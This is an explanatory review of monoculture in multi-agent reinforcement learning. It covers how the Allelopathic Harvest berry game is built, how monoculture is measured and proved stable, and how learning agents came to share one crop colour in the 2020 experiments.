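# Monoculture in multi-agent resource-sharing games: how it is measured, how it develops in training, and how rules affect it

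## The berry-planting game and the agents that learn it

In research on learning agents that share a resource, a monoculture is a state in which one option fills the whole resource, such as a common field where every plant bears red berries. Researchers study monocultures in small simulated worlds where a dozen or two computer players gather food, change what grows and interfere with one another. In some of these worlds, the players earn most when they all cultivate the same thing, but they have different preferences about what that should be, and cultivating takes time that each of them could spend eating. The main test bed is Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-planting game that researchers at the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2020. It is named after allelopathy, the botanical term for plants suppressing the growth of their neighbours.

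### Learning by trial and error, in company

The players learn through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) sets out the usual vocabulary. At each step an agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a probability for each possible action. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, which is one complete play of the game. In the berry game the policy is a neural network with random starting weights, and the agent isn't told the rules, so at first it moves about and fires its beams aimlessly.

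An agent's training steps are the total steps in all the episodes it has played. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) trained each agent for a billion steps, or half a million episodes of the berry game, for the benchmark runs in *Melting Pot 2.0*. A seed is one independent training run with its own random starting point. Researchers run several seeds because the same set-up can produce different outcomes, and a striking outcome in one seed may be luck.

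Agents in these games have only partial observation. In Allelopathic Harvest, each agent sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, most of it in front, so it never sees how much of the whole field is red. Most of the experiments also use independent learning, in which each agent trains its own network on only its own experience. For each agent, the other agents are part of the environment, so the environment keeps changing as they learn. An action that brought reward early in training may stop bringing it later just because the other agents' behavior has changed.

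Two ideas from game theory help describe where such learners end up. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could earn more by changing only its own policy. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. A Nash equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), which describes a collection of test games called Melting Pot, includes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players who both defect get 1 point each. Neither can do better by changing alone, yet they would get 3 each if both cooperated. In Bach or Stravinsky, from the same collection, if both players pick the same composer, the one who prefers that composer gets 3 points and the other gets 2. If they pick differently, they get nothing. Both ways of agreeing are Nash equilibria and Pareto optimal, so neither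 idea is enough to determine which composer to pick. The berry game has much the same structure, but the agents must also do physical work.

### The apple game of 2017

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes an important precursor with only one crop, in which independent learners were rewarded for collecting apples. A picked apple had a 10% chance of regrowing per step if there were more than four apples within two squares, a 1% chance if there were one or two, and no chance if there were none. A patch that the agents picked bare therefore stayed bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Agents could also fire a time-out beam that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps. They got no reward for firing and no penalty for being hit, but they couldn't collect apples while removed.

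An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. In groups, agents went from wandering at random to heading for dense patches over roughly the first 900 episodes, and they learned not to use the beam, which brought no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful during this period. Then the agents became so good at picking that the stock began to collapse within each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. The harvest began to recover near episode 1,500, as agents learned to remove rivals with the beam, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more abundant too. With some agents always in time-out, fewer were picking, so the apples lasted and the harvest rose to slightly above its original level.

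Further runs support this reading. With the beam disabled, the agents learned much less sustainable habits. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, that agent kept to a small territory, drove the others off and collected more than they did. On maps with walls, which make it easier to keep others out, incomes grew more unequal.

The experiment shows that members' skill can be a misleading measure of how well a group is doing, since the agents' income fell while they were getting better at picking apples. But the agents had no rival conventions to choose between, because there was only one kind of apple and they all valued it equally. Their common problem was how much to take.

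### The rules of Allelopathic Harvest

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, added the missing choice by giving the crop several colours and letting agents change the colours. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in the smaller version that Agapiou and colleagues describe, which has 16 agents, three colours and episodes of 2,000 steps.

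Each episode starts with 116 red, 116 green and 116 blue plants, all unripe. An agent eats a ripe berry by walking over it, and the plant becomes unripe again. Agents cannot eat unripe berries, but they can change their colour with a planting beam, which has no effect on ripe ones. Planting earns no reward. Each agent has a "taste" for one colour, which means only that it earns 2 points for eating a berry of that colour and 1 point for any other.

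On every step, an unripe berry ripens with probability

p = 5 × 10⁻⁶ × n,

where n is the number of plants of its colour on the whole map. At the start n is 116 and the average wait is about 1,700 steps, which is most of the episode. In an all-red field of 348 plants it would be about 575. If agents eat berries as soon as they ripen, the field yields on average 5 × 10⁻⁶ × (R² + G² + B²) berries per step, where R, G and B are the numbers of red, green and blue plants. That comes to 0.20 for the even mix and 0.61 for a monoculture.

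If the agents share the harvest equally, each collects about 25 berries over an episode in an evenly mixed field, worth 34 points to an agent that prefers one of the three colours. In a field that was red from the first step, each would collect about 76 berries, worth 151 points to an agent that prefers red and 76 to one that prefers green. Scores in actual episodes are lower because the agents must first replant the field. An agent that prefers green does best in a green field, but it would still score more than twice as much in a red field as in the even mix it starts with.

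Agents also carry a zapping beam. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. If the target is hit again within 50 steps, it is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points. A zap can be a sanction, meaning a punishment for behaviour that a group disapproves of or a rule forbids. But agents can also use zaps to clear a competitor away from a ripe berry, as they did with the time-out beam in the apple game, so a count of zaps is a poor measure of punishment.

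An agent's avatar takes the colour that the agent last planted. Eating a berry can turn the avatar a neutral colour, which makes habitual eaters recognisable. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) set the the probability of this change at 1 − m, where m, the monoculture fraction, is the share of all berries that have the most common colour. The probability falls as one colour takes over so that agents willing to plant don't look like shirkers when there is little left to replant.

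### One episode for an agent in the minority

In a hypothetical game, ten of the sixteen agents prefer red berries and six prefer green. This example follows one of the agents that prefer green.

At the first step, the agent's window shows unripe berries in three colours but no ripe ones. The agent turns a blue berry green, and its avatar also turns green. The field will now yield slightly more green berries and slightly fewer blue ones, but the total yield barely changes. R² + G² + B² rises from 40,368 to 40,370, which adds one berry every 100,000 steps. Twenty steps later, an agent with a red avatar passes by and turns the same berry red.

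This is the start-up problem, the difficulty of starting joint work when few others contribute or others back a different option. A colour yields a high reward only when a great many plants share it, and one agent cannot plant that many while others undo its work. It can keep planting green, probably for nothing, or plant red and help build a field that rewards it less. It can also zap the red planter, or stop planting and look for the few berries that ripen anyway. Köster and colleagues describe the motive for holding back at this stage as fear that one's efforts will be in vain. This fear is figurative for a reinforcement learner, whose learning algorithm makes planting rarer because planting does not raise the agent's score on average.

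Suppose the red planters prevail, and by step 1,000 the field has 300 red plants, 24 green and 24 blue. Ripe red berries are then easy to find. Turning a leftover blue berry red would still add about 2.8 berries to the group's harvest over the remaining 1,000 steps, but the agent that did it would get only a sixteenth of that, or 0.17 of a berry. It can get as much by eating for six steps. If finding and replanting a blue berry takes more than six steps, the agent does better by eating, and the group goes without the extra berries.

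Here the agent faces the free-rider problem, the temptation to eat and leave the planting to others. A preference for red berries has little effect on this temptation. It doubles both the points from the extra red berries and the points from eating in the meantime, so the break-even point is again about six steps.

Six steps is an overestimate, because the agents discount later rewards. Both the 2020 and the 2021 experiments use a discount rate of 0.99 per step, which makes a point 100 steps away worth 0.37 of a point now, and a point 500 steps away worth less than 0.01. With this discount, the replanted berry is worth less to its planter than a single step of eating. Any benefit also arrives late and mixed with the effects of fifteen other agents' actions, so it is hard for the algorithm to credit it to the planting. Maisonhaute and colleagues list temporal credit assignment, the problem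 of tracing a reward to the actions that led to it, among the main obstacles in reinforcement learning.

The episode ends at step 2,000, and the field goes back to 116 plants of each colour. Only what the networks have learned carries over to the next episode. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the same two problems therefore also arise across training. Early on, few agents work steadily towards any colour. Later, when most of them do, each can benefit from the others' work without contributing.

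### Three versions of the game

The experiments use three main versions of the game, whose differences affect how their results compare. The 2020 game of Köster and colleagues is the largest, with 685 plants. Its ripening rule has both a linear and a cubic term, so going from an even five-way split to a monoculture multiplies a plant's chance of ripening by between 5 and 125. In the three-colour game above, the factor is exactly 3. The 2020 game therefore has a much greater reward for completing a monoculture and a much greater penalty for stopping partway.

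Vinitsky and colleagues built their 2021 version on Melting Pot, where a standard episode of this game lasts 2,000 steps. They halved the ripening probability per plant and reported 384 places where berries grow, compared with 348 in Melting Pot. The two figures may be the same number with two digits swapped. In 2024, Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues mads a version for *Altared Environments* that added an altar, a visible spot that displays an approved berry colour.

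| | 2020 version | 2021 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Berry colours | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Usual tastes | 6 agents for each of four colours, none for the fifth | 8 red, 8 green, none blue | 8 red, 8 green, none blue |
| Steps per episode | 8,000 | 2,000 (Melting Pot standard) | 2,000 |
| Ripening | rises steeply with the number of plants of that colour | rises in proportion to that number | rises in proportion to the share of the commonest colour |
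| Effect of a zap on its target | removal for 200 steps | freeze for 25 steps; a second hit within 50 steps brings removal for 25 steps and −10 points | −10 points |
| Learning algorithm | actor-critic | A3C, also actor-critic | PPO |

In an actor-critic method, one output of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward. Training uses the estimate to adjust how the network chooses actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a related method that keeps each change to the policy small.

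The zap varies most between versions of the game. In the 2020 version, the target loses only time, and the agent that fired must wait 200 steps before firing again. In *Altared Environments*, a single hit takes away as much reward as the target earns from five berries of its favourite colour, or ten of any other, so agents have a much stronger reason to avoid whatever gets them zapped.

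## How monoculture is measured and why it can be stable

A field that is 58% red is a long way from uniform in one version of the game and much nearer to it in another, because the versions differ in how many colours they have and how steeply ripening rises. The basic measure in all of them is the monoculture fraction,

m(s) = berries of the most common colour ÷ all berries,

where s is the state of the game at one moment. Ripe and unripe berries both count. A field with 300 red plants, 24 green and 24 blue has m = 300/348, or 0.86. With K colours the lowest possible value is 1/K, which is 0.2 for five colours and 0.33 for three.

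One moment says little about how a group plays, so Köster and colleagues average m over all the states that the agents' policies lead to:

m̄ = Σ m(s) μ(s),

where μ(s) is the share of the time that the game spends in state s.

Measured monoculture depends on the period it covers, because every standard episode starts from an even mix. Suppose monoculture in a three-colour field rises steadily from 0.33 to 0.9 over the first 1,000 steps and stays there for the remaining 1,000. The average is 0.76 over the whole episode and 0.9 over the second half. Vinitsky and colleagues report only the second half.

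The measurement also depends on what gets averaged. If the agents turn the field all red in half of the episodes and all green in the other half, m is 1 at the end of every episode. But the field averaged over all episodes is half red and half green, so its largest share is only 0.5. Averaging the colours over several seeds can have the same effect.

### The rest of the field

m ignores everything except the leading colour. Entropy takes in the others. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the shares of the colours, it is

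H = −Σ bₖ ln bₖ,

measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It is 0 for a monoculture and ln K for an even mix, or 1.61 with five colours and 1.10 with three. Köster and colleagues use it to compare experimental conditions. At m = 0.58, the level at which planting stalled in their 2020 runs, entropy is 1.26 if the four other colours share the remainder equally and 0.68 if the remainder is all one colour.

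But a field can have lower entropy than another and still be further from a monoculture. A field that is half red and half green has an entropy of 0.69. One that is 80% red and 5% each of four other colours has an entropy of 0.78, so the half-and-half field looks more uniform by this measure.

You can't tell from either number which colour is ahead. That requires the full list of shares, which is a position on the colour simplex, the set of all possible mixes. With three colours the simplex is a triangle. Each corner is a monoculture, the centre is the even mix, and a field of half red and half green is at the middle of an edge. Vinitsky and colleagues plot each run as a trail of dots that darken as training goes on, which shows which corner the run moves towards and whether it stays there. They point out that the centre is ambiguous, because agents whose field stays there may all be free-riding,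 or they may be planting constantly and undoing one another's work.

### Comparing one version with another

A simple rescaling removes the effect of the number of colours:

(m − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K).

The rescaled value is 0 for an even mix and 1 for a monoculture. An m of 0.58 rescales to 0.475 with five colours but only 0.37 with three. With three colours, m would have to be 0.65 to give 0.475.

The rescaling does nothing about the ripening rule. Let F(b) be the chance per step that an unripe berry ripens when its colour has a share b of the field. If agents eat berries as soon as they ripen, the harvest is proportional to Σ bₖF(bₖ). In the three-colour game of Agapiou and colleagues, F is a straight line. In the 2020 game it curves upwards, and the appendix by Köster and colleagues gives it as

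p = 0.0000025b + 0.000009b³,

where b is this time the number of berries of the same colour.

These coefficients can't be right as printed. Each colour starts with 137 berries, for which the formula gives a "probability" of about 23, and the value passes 1 at 49 berries. Every berry would ripen almost at once, and since the planting beam has no effect on ripe berries, there would be hardly anything to plant. Reading b as a share of the field instead makes ripening too rare. An all-red field of 685 plants would produce about 63 berries in 8,000 steps, fewer than three per agent. *Allelopathic Harvest Open*, the documentation for a port of the later three-colour game, describes ripening in words and gives no coefficients. Unless the original game code settles the question, only the general shape of the 2020 curve is reliable, which is that it rises and gets steeper as it does.

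The table uses the cubic F(b) = b³ in place of that curve. Its figures are illustrative calculations, not experimental results, and it gives each harvest as a share of the yield of an all-red field.

| Five-colour field | m | Rescaled m | Entropy (nats) | Harvest, linear F | Harvest, cubic F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each colour | 0.20 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 50% red, 50% green | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
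| 58% red, 10.5% of each other colour | 0.58 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 58% red, 42% green | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 80% red, 5% of each other colour | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| All red | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the cubic, a field at m = 0.58 gives between 11% and 14% of the full harvest. In a three-colour game with linear ripening, the same m gives 42% if the other two colours are equally common. So if the cubic is roughly correct, agents that stopped at 0.58 in 2020 passed up most of the possible harvest, and agents with the same m in a later version would pass up much less.

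### Distance from what tastes predict

Köster and colleagues use the word "convention" only for joint behaviour that differs from what the agents' tastes alone would produce. If nearly all agents prefer red, for example, a red field takes hardly any compromise. They measure it with a "degree of conventionality", C, which is the distance between the average colour mix observed in play and the mix expected if every agent worked only for its own favourite colour, ignoring other uses of its time. They assume that all agents are equally able to change the field, so each colour's predicted share is the share of agents that prefer it.

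C needs an index of what the group has done. Köster and colleagues require that this index depend on the agents' actions, that it stay the same when a free rider is added, and that the outcomes favoured by different groups fall on different corners of the simplex. The list of colour shares meets all three conditions. It meets the free-rider condition because an agent that eats and never plants leaves the colours as they were.

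The choice of distance is left open. One convenient choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two mixes' shares. It equals the fraction of one mix that would have to change to match the other.

Take a field with 58% red, 14% of each of three other colours and none of the fifth, which no agent prefers. With four equal groups, tastes predict 25% of each preferred colour. Red is 33 points over its prediction and the others are under theirs, so C is 0.33. Now let the groups have 11, 5, 4 and 4 members, with red the largest. Tastes alone predict 46% red, and C falls to 0.12. Both fields have the same m, but in the second case it is close to what the agents' tastes would have produced anyway. (If the fifth colour takes an equal part of the remainder, the distances become 0.44 and 0.23.)

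Agents that never plant would score higher on conventionality, C, than agents that have made most of the field one colour. At the start of an episode, before anyone has planted, each colour has 20% of the field. For the groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, that is a distance of 0.27 from the prediction, more than twice the distance for the field that is 58% red. Köster and colleagues count the state in which no colour is widespread among the game's conventions, so they may not consider this a problem. But to tell whether the agents have agreed on something, a reader needs m as well as C.

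In the later versions, eight agents usually prefer red and eight prefer green. With these tastes, an all-red or all-green field has a C of 0.5. An all-blue field has a C of 1, the highest possible, though no agent prefers blue. A high C therefore shows that the agents have moved away from their tastes, but they may not have gained by doing so.

### What a uniform field doesn't tell you

All of these measures describe only the field, so they would be the same whether three agents did all the planting while thirteen ate or all sixteen shared the work. C is meant to be insensitive to free riders, so m can be near 1 while many agents free-ride, as they did in one of the 2024 experiments. To detect free riding, researchers have to count planting actions or look at the agents' avatars.

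An avatar's colour becomes less informative as m rises, because eating then turns the avatar neutral less often. At m = 0.9 in the game of Vinitsky and colleagues, an agent that planted once and then stopped would keep its colour for about ten berries on average.

A uniform field doesn't show that the agents share a policy, since one may plant red, another may zap whoever plants green, and a third may only eat. Agents that do share a policy may also fail to produce a uniform field. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* includes a test that fills all sixteen places with copies of a single trained network, in a version where every player prefers red. If the network has learned to leave the planting to others, nobody plants and m stays at one third. The term "algorithmic monoculture" refers to this kind of sameness among agents, which can come from a shared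 model or training recipe, and m doesn't measure it.

In other tests by Agapiou and colleagues, four newcomers that prefer red join twelve agents chosen for their tendency to plant green. The field may well turn green whatever the newcomers do, so we could learn little about them from m. The benchmark instead scores the newcomers by their own rewards, which depend on how well they get by under a convention they would not have chosen.

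### Why a lone agent gains little by breaking a monoculture

Köster and colleagues prove that monocultures are Nash equilibria under certain conditions. They start with a field that is already all red and a group whose policies keep it that way. They call a policy cooperative if it leaves m at 1 and a defection if it lowers the average m. An agent that only eats therefore counts as cooperating, because there is nothing left to plant.

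Now one agent defects. Let d be the share of the field that it can replant, which the proof assumes to be small, and let t be the number of times more it earns from a berry of its favourite colour than from a red one. F must rise and curve upwards. The monoculture is then an equilibrium if

t < [F(1) − F(1 − d)] ÷ F(d).

A defector that prefers red has nothing to gain, because replanting takes time and slows the ripening of the berries it likes best. A defector that prefers green does best by planting green. The green berries ripen at rate F(d) and are worth t each, so it gains t × F(d), while the rate for red drops from F(1) to F(1 − d). Because F curves upwards from zero, it rises more between 1 − d and 1 than between 0 and d, so the defector would lose if it valued both colours equally. Its preference for green makes up for the loss only if t is at least (F(1) − F(1 − d)) / F(d).

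In most of the 2020 experiments t was 2. Köster and colleagues plot the limit for a range of values of d, and it is very high when d is small. As an illustrative calculation, take d = 0.05. With the cubic, F(1) − F(0.95) is 0.1426 and F(0.05) is 0.000125, so the limit is about 1,141. To gain from planting green berries, an agent would have to value them more than a thousand times as much as red ones.

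With linear ripening, the same calculation gives 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1, and any preference violates the condition. A straight line also fails the requirement that F curve upwards. Read literally, the theorem doesn't cover the later linear versions.

That result owes more to the bookkeeping than to the game. F is the chance that a single berry ripens, whereas a harvest is the number of berries times that chance. The proof compares only the chances, although there are nineteen red plants for every green one when d is 0.05. If bF(b) takes the place of F(b), a linear ripening rule gives

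(1 − 0.95²) ÷ 0.05² = 39,

and the cubic gives about 29,700. In the 348-plant field, a defector that turned 17 plants green would cost the group about 115 red berries over 2,000 steps and add about 3 green ones. The limit for the linear game works out at 2/d − 1, so with t = 2 the defector would have to replant two thirds of the field before it came out ahead.

This still assumes that all the agents share each colour's harvest equally. If the defector instead keeps every green berry for itself, it bears only a sixteenth of the loss in red berries, and at d = 0.05 the limit drops from 39 to about 2.4. With t = 2, a private patch of 22 plants, or 6% of the field, would be enough to leave the defector better off. This calculation overstates the defector's gain because it ignores the time spent planting and guarding. But holding a patch is plausible, since the only armed agent in the apple game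 kept a small territory and drove the others off. In the steeper 2020 game the corresponding limit is still above 1,200.

The margin may be thinner in the 2024 version, where the ripening rate follows the share of the most common colour. If that rate applies to every plant, a small green patch ripens as fast as the red berries around it. Even with equal sharing, the limit at d = 0.05 is then only 2.05, just above t = 2. A monoculture can therefore still be stable under linear growth, but this depends on details that hardly matter under cubic growth.

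The theorem also covers only whether a monoculture persists, not how it forms. It assumes a field that is already uniform, while standard episodes start from an even mix. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have other equilibria. A Nash equilibrium also means only that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. If all eight agents that prefer green changed their policies together, they might replant the whole field and double their reward per berry.

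### Who gains from a monoculture

The second theorem is that monocultures are Pareto optimal whenever the group contains at least two different favourites. Köster and colleagues argue that everyone gains from moving closer to a monoculture, because the total harvest is largest when m is 1. Switching from one monoculture to another, however, helps the agents that prefer the new colour and hurts those that prefer the old one.

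The conclusion holds for a colour that at least one agent prefers, because in an all-red field with equal sharing, the agents that prefer red already earn as much as the game allows, and any change would reduce their earnings.

A monoculture of a colour that nobody prefers is not Pareto optimal, and both the 2020 game and the later ones normally include such a colour. In the three-colour game, it is blue. Replacing an all-blue field with an all-red one would double the income of the agents that prefer red and leave the others' income unchanged. Yet by the yield calculation, the blue monoculture is just as stable against a lone defector as the red one, and some of the runs by Vinitsky and colleagues ended up with mostly blue fields.

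At least if the agents share the harvest, even those that prefer green do better in a red field than in an even mix. *Allelopathic Harvest Open* takes a more negative view of monocultures in general, and its list of the game's bad equilibria includes those that benefit one group while "starving the others". That description is too strong for this game when the harvest is shared.

On the way to a monoculture, however, a rise in m can leave some agents worse off. In a field that is half red and half green, with linear ripening and equal sharing, an agent that prefers green earns 75% of what it would get in an all-red field. As red spreads, its income falls to a low of 67% when the field is two thirds red, and returns to 75% only when red reaches 83%. With cubic ripening, its income is back to its starting level when red reaches about 62%. Until then, the agent does better if the field stays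 evenly divided.

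## 2020: agents settle on one colour without being given a rule

The equilibrium theorem doesn't show how a group could reach a monoculture. Köster and colleagues studied this experimentally. Their agents don't know one another's tastes and can't send messages, and nobody rewards them for planting a particular colour. In several runs, one colour still came to dominate the field, and some agents that preferred other colours helped plant it.

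### Conventions from habit

Köster and colleagues wanted to know whether a group can form a convention through habit alone. Theorists have mostly explained conventions in two ways. In classical game theory, people reason their way to them. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, most chose Grand Central station, because each person can guess what the other will guess. In evolutionary accounts, successful customs spread through selection or imitation without anyone having to work them out, as in the popular story of money replacing barter.

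The account based on habit comes from neuroscience, which distinguishes two kinds of learning. A model-based learner uses knowledge of how the world works to predict the result of an action. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how well each action has turned out and adjusts it a little after each new experience. The two respond differently when something loses its value. If a favourite café starts serving bad coffee, a model-based learner stops going as soon as it hears the news, while a model-free learner keeps going until it has had several bad cups.

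Köster and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher David Hume, in which two rowers fall into a common rhythm without promising each other anything. If the wind changes, the rowers have to find a new rhythm by trial and error. The researchers accept that people may reason their way to some conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, and only later follow them out of habit, but argue that habit learning can also produce a convention by itself. The berry game can test this because the agents' learning algorithm is model-free. A positive result would show that a convention doesn't require reasoning, but not how people arrived at a particular convention.

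Zschache (2017) had already found, in simulations of abstract coordination games, that players using melioration learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, could establish conventions. Players in those games choose from a short list of options, whereas agents in the berry game first have to discover that planting is useful. They also cannot learn what a monoculture yields by acting alone, because a single agent cannot plant one.

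Nunner, Przepiorka and Janssen (2022), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in the Emergence of Conventions*, compared reinforcement-learning models with human behaviour in a repeated volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group. The models fitted human behaviour better when the simulated players favoured immediate rewards over future ones and when following the convention was rewarded without delay. This supports habit as an explanation of some human conventions, but in the berry game the benefit of planting always comes later.

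### Four starting conditions

Köster and colleagues varied the field's starting colours and the agents' colour preferences to separate the free-rider problem from the start-up problem. The field began each episode either all yellow or with five colours in equal numbers. The 24 agents either all preferred yellow or formed four groups of six, each with a different favourite colour.

| Field at the start | Tastes | Source of difficulty | Result |
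|---|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | None | Highest harvest |
| All yellow | Four equal groups | Unequal rewards | Highest harvest; agents stop planting and zapping |
| Five colours | All prefer yellow | Free-riding | Lower harvest; m stalls near 0.58 |
| Five colours | Four equal groups | Free-riding and start-up | Lowest harvest; more zapping; no colour gets far ahead |

In the all-yellow field with mixed tastes, three quarters of the agents had a reason to want another colour. Untrained agents plant at random, so they would have disturbed the field at first, but they learned to leave it yellow. The authors also mention, without showing the data, a run in which every agent preferred red but the field started yellow. The agents didn't turn it red, although a red field would have doubled everyone's income.

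The drop in the agents' income as red spreads may explain why. With the cubic ripening curve used earlier as a stand-in for the real one, income would fall to about 17% of its starting level and recover only when the field was 84% red. The test is limited, however, because every episode began with a fresh yellow field, so the monoculture only had to last 8,000 steps at a time.

When all the agents prefer yellow and the field starts with five colours, their tastes don't conflict. They have 8,000 steps to replant 548 of the 685 plants, or about 23 each, yet they stop well short of a monoculture. Köster and colleagues attribute the shortfall to free-riding, because the start-up problem, as they define it, requires groups with different tastes.

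Adding rival tastes lowers the harvest further, and this extra loss is the paper's measure of the start-up problem. The four groups replant a great deal but undo much of each other's work. Agents with a shared taste plant even more, and their work accumulates.

Most runs lasted 10 million steps (1,250 episodes), and Köster and colleagues present most of their results over time as single runs. The ranking of the four conditions makes sense, but single runs can't show how much the size of the gaps between them depends on chance.

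### Why planting stops near 58%

With one shared taste, the average monoculture fraction m̄ levelled off at about 0.58. Köster and colleagues describe this as the point after which an agent gains more from eating than from planting, whether or not it likes the leading colour. Because m̄ includes the early part of each episode, the field was probably a little more uniform by the end.

As a colour spreads, ripe berries become easier to find, so an agent gives up more by planting. Each replanted berry also increases the harvest by a smaller proportion.

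An illustrative calculation shows how this could stop the planting. Assume that ripening follows the cubic curve, that agents share all berries equally and eat them as soon as they ripen, and that the four trailing colours are equally common. With a discount rate of 0.99 per step, a lasting increase in income is worth about 100 times the increase per step. The value of turning one trailing plant into the leading colour, measured in steps of eating, is then

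100 × (increase in the agent's income per step) ÷ (its current income per step).

The number of agents cancels out, because an agent gets one twenty-fourth of both the extra berries and the berries it would otherwise eat.

| m | Value to an agent that prefers the leading colour | Value to an agent that prefers a trailing colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 steps | 0 steps |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
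| 0.40 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.58 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

(The second column assumes that the replanted berry isn't one of the agent's favourites.)

Planting takes at least one step, so an agent gains from it only when the value is above 1. No agent gains when the colours are evenly mixed, but all of them do once one colour has a modest lead, starting with the agents that prefer that colour. Later the value is close to 400 ÷ (685 × m), which drops to 1 at m = 0.58 whatever colour an agent prefers.

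This rough calculation matches the measured figure more closely than one should expect, because it ignores the time agents spend walking to a plant and the true ripening curve is uncertain. With linear ripening, the value would stay below half a step at every m, and planting would never be worthwhile. Köster and colleagues say they chose the curve's coefficients so that agents could discover the benefits of replanting and would be drawn towards one colour. Their results therefore show that habit learners can form a convention in a game designed to make this possible, but not how often they would do so in other games.

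The calculation also suggests that short-sightedness accounts for much of what Köster and colleagues call free-riding. Without discounting, an agent at m = 0.58 would gain as much from replanting a berry halfway through an episode as from 40 steps of eating. A selfish agent that valued all its rewards in the episode equally would therefore keep planting well past 0.58. Köster and colleagues suggest that getting further may require the kind of coordination that model-based thinking allows. A longer planning horizon might be enough, although it would make it harder for the learning algorithm to trace a reward to the planting that led to it. Köster and colleagues report no runs with a different discount rate.

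### Eleven proposed stable states

From these results Köster and colleagues infer that a game with K colours has at least 2K + 1 stable states:

- one state of conflict, in which no colour is widespread and m̄ is about 1/K;
- K partial monocultures, one for each colour, with m̄ near 0.58;
- K full monocultures, with m̄ near 1.

With five colours that makes eleven.

The evidence is strongest for full monocultures, because the equilibrium theorem covers them and the experiments with an all-yellow field agree with it. But the agents did not reach a full monoculture from most of the starting conditions that Köster and colleagues tried. Only observation supports the other states. The count of K partial monocultures assumes that the colours are interchangeable, although in the default game one of the five is no agent's favourite.

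"Stable" means something weaker here than in the theorem. A field at 70% red would not return to 58%, because a plant changes colour only if an agent replants it. The figure of 0.58 is where agents stop when they start from an even mix.

The state of conflict may be temporary. Vinitsky and colleagues found that in their version of the game, most of the change in planting took place during the first 100 million steps of training, ten times the length of most runs in the 2020 study. A group still in conflict after 10 million steps could be stuck or just learning slowly.

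### Agents that change sides

To look more closely at how conventions form, Köster and colleagues trained groups of unequal size for longer. Eleven agents preferred red, and the other three groups had five, four and four members. Each episode still started with five equally common colours in the field.

At first each group learned to plant its own colour. Red then spread, with green and yellow as secondary colours. The agents that preferred blue began to plant red, and later those that preferred yellow did the same, and yellow planting collapsed. Köster and colleagues don't report a similar switch by the green group. Total planting fell throughout, which they take as a sign that the agents were overwriting one another's work less.

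The red group made up less than half the population, so it could not prevail by numbers alone. Its colour spread because agents with other tastes changed what they planted. This is the study's clearest case of a convention as defined in the paper.

The cubic curve may explain the switch. An agent that prefers yellow earns 2 points for a yellow berry and 1 for a red one. When it changes the colour of an unripe green berry, it speeds up the ripening of berries of the new colour. If the agents share the harvest equally, red is the better choice once red plants outnumber yellow ones by a factor of ∛2, or about 1.26. In a field with enough red plants, planting red is followed by slightly more reward on average, so the learning algorithm gradually makes it more common without the agent calculating the threshold.

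If each group's share of the field matched its share of the population, red would be more than twice as common as any other colour. Red would then be the best choice for every group almost from the start, so the delay before the blue and yellow groups switched would reflect how slowly the agents learn.

The detailed account of who switched and when comes from one run. Köster and colleagues say that other seeds gave similar results, and they show the berry colours for one of those seeds. The spread of a plurality's colour is therefore better supported than the order in which the groups switched.

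### The size of the largest group

In another set of runs, Köster and colleagues varied how many of the 24 agents preferred yellow and divided the rest equally among red, green and blue. The results fell into two clusters. In seven runs yellow spread widely and the agents ate many berries, while in the others no colour got far ahead and the harvest stayed low.

All seven successful runs had a large yellow group, but some groups with many yellow members failed. Agents hardly ever planted the leading colour when its group was below a certain size. Above that size, planting rose quickly to the level needed for m̄ = 0.58 and then stopped rising. The harvest closely followed how much agents planted the leading colour.

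Researchers who study collective action call such a threshold a critical mass. The usual models assume one, for example by having each person join once enough others have. Nobody programmed a threshold into the berry agents. An agent in a large group has more others planting the same colour, so its own planting is less likely to be wasted.

This result is better supported than those from the single trajectories because it appears across a set of runs. The critical size may still depend on how long the agents train, since a group of eleven was large enough in the long training run described above.

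### Stronger and more varied tastes

Köster and colleagues set 16 agents with the usual 2-to-1 preference against 8 agents whose reward for their favourite colour varied from run to run. When that reward was very high, the smaller group could shift the field towards its own colour.

By the same reasoning, an agent that values its favourite colour t times as much as the rival does better to switch once the rival is more than ∛t times as common. For t = 8 the rival must be more than twice as common, and for t = 27 more than three times. Agents with strong tastes therefore switch much later than the majority, who switch once the other colour is about 26% more common.

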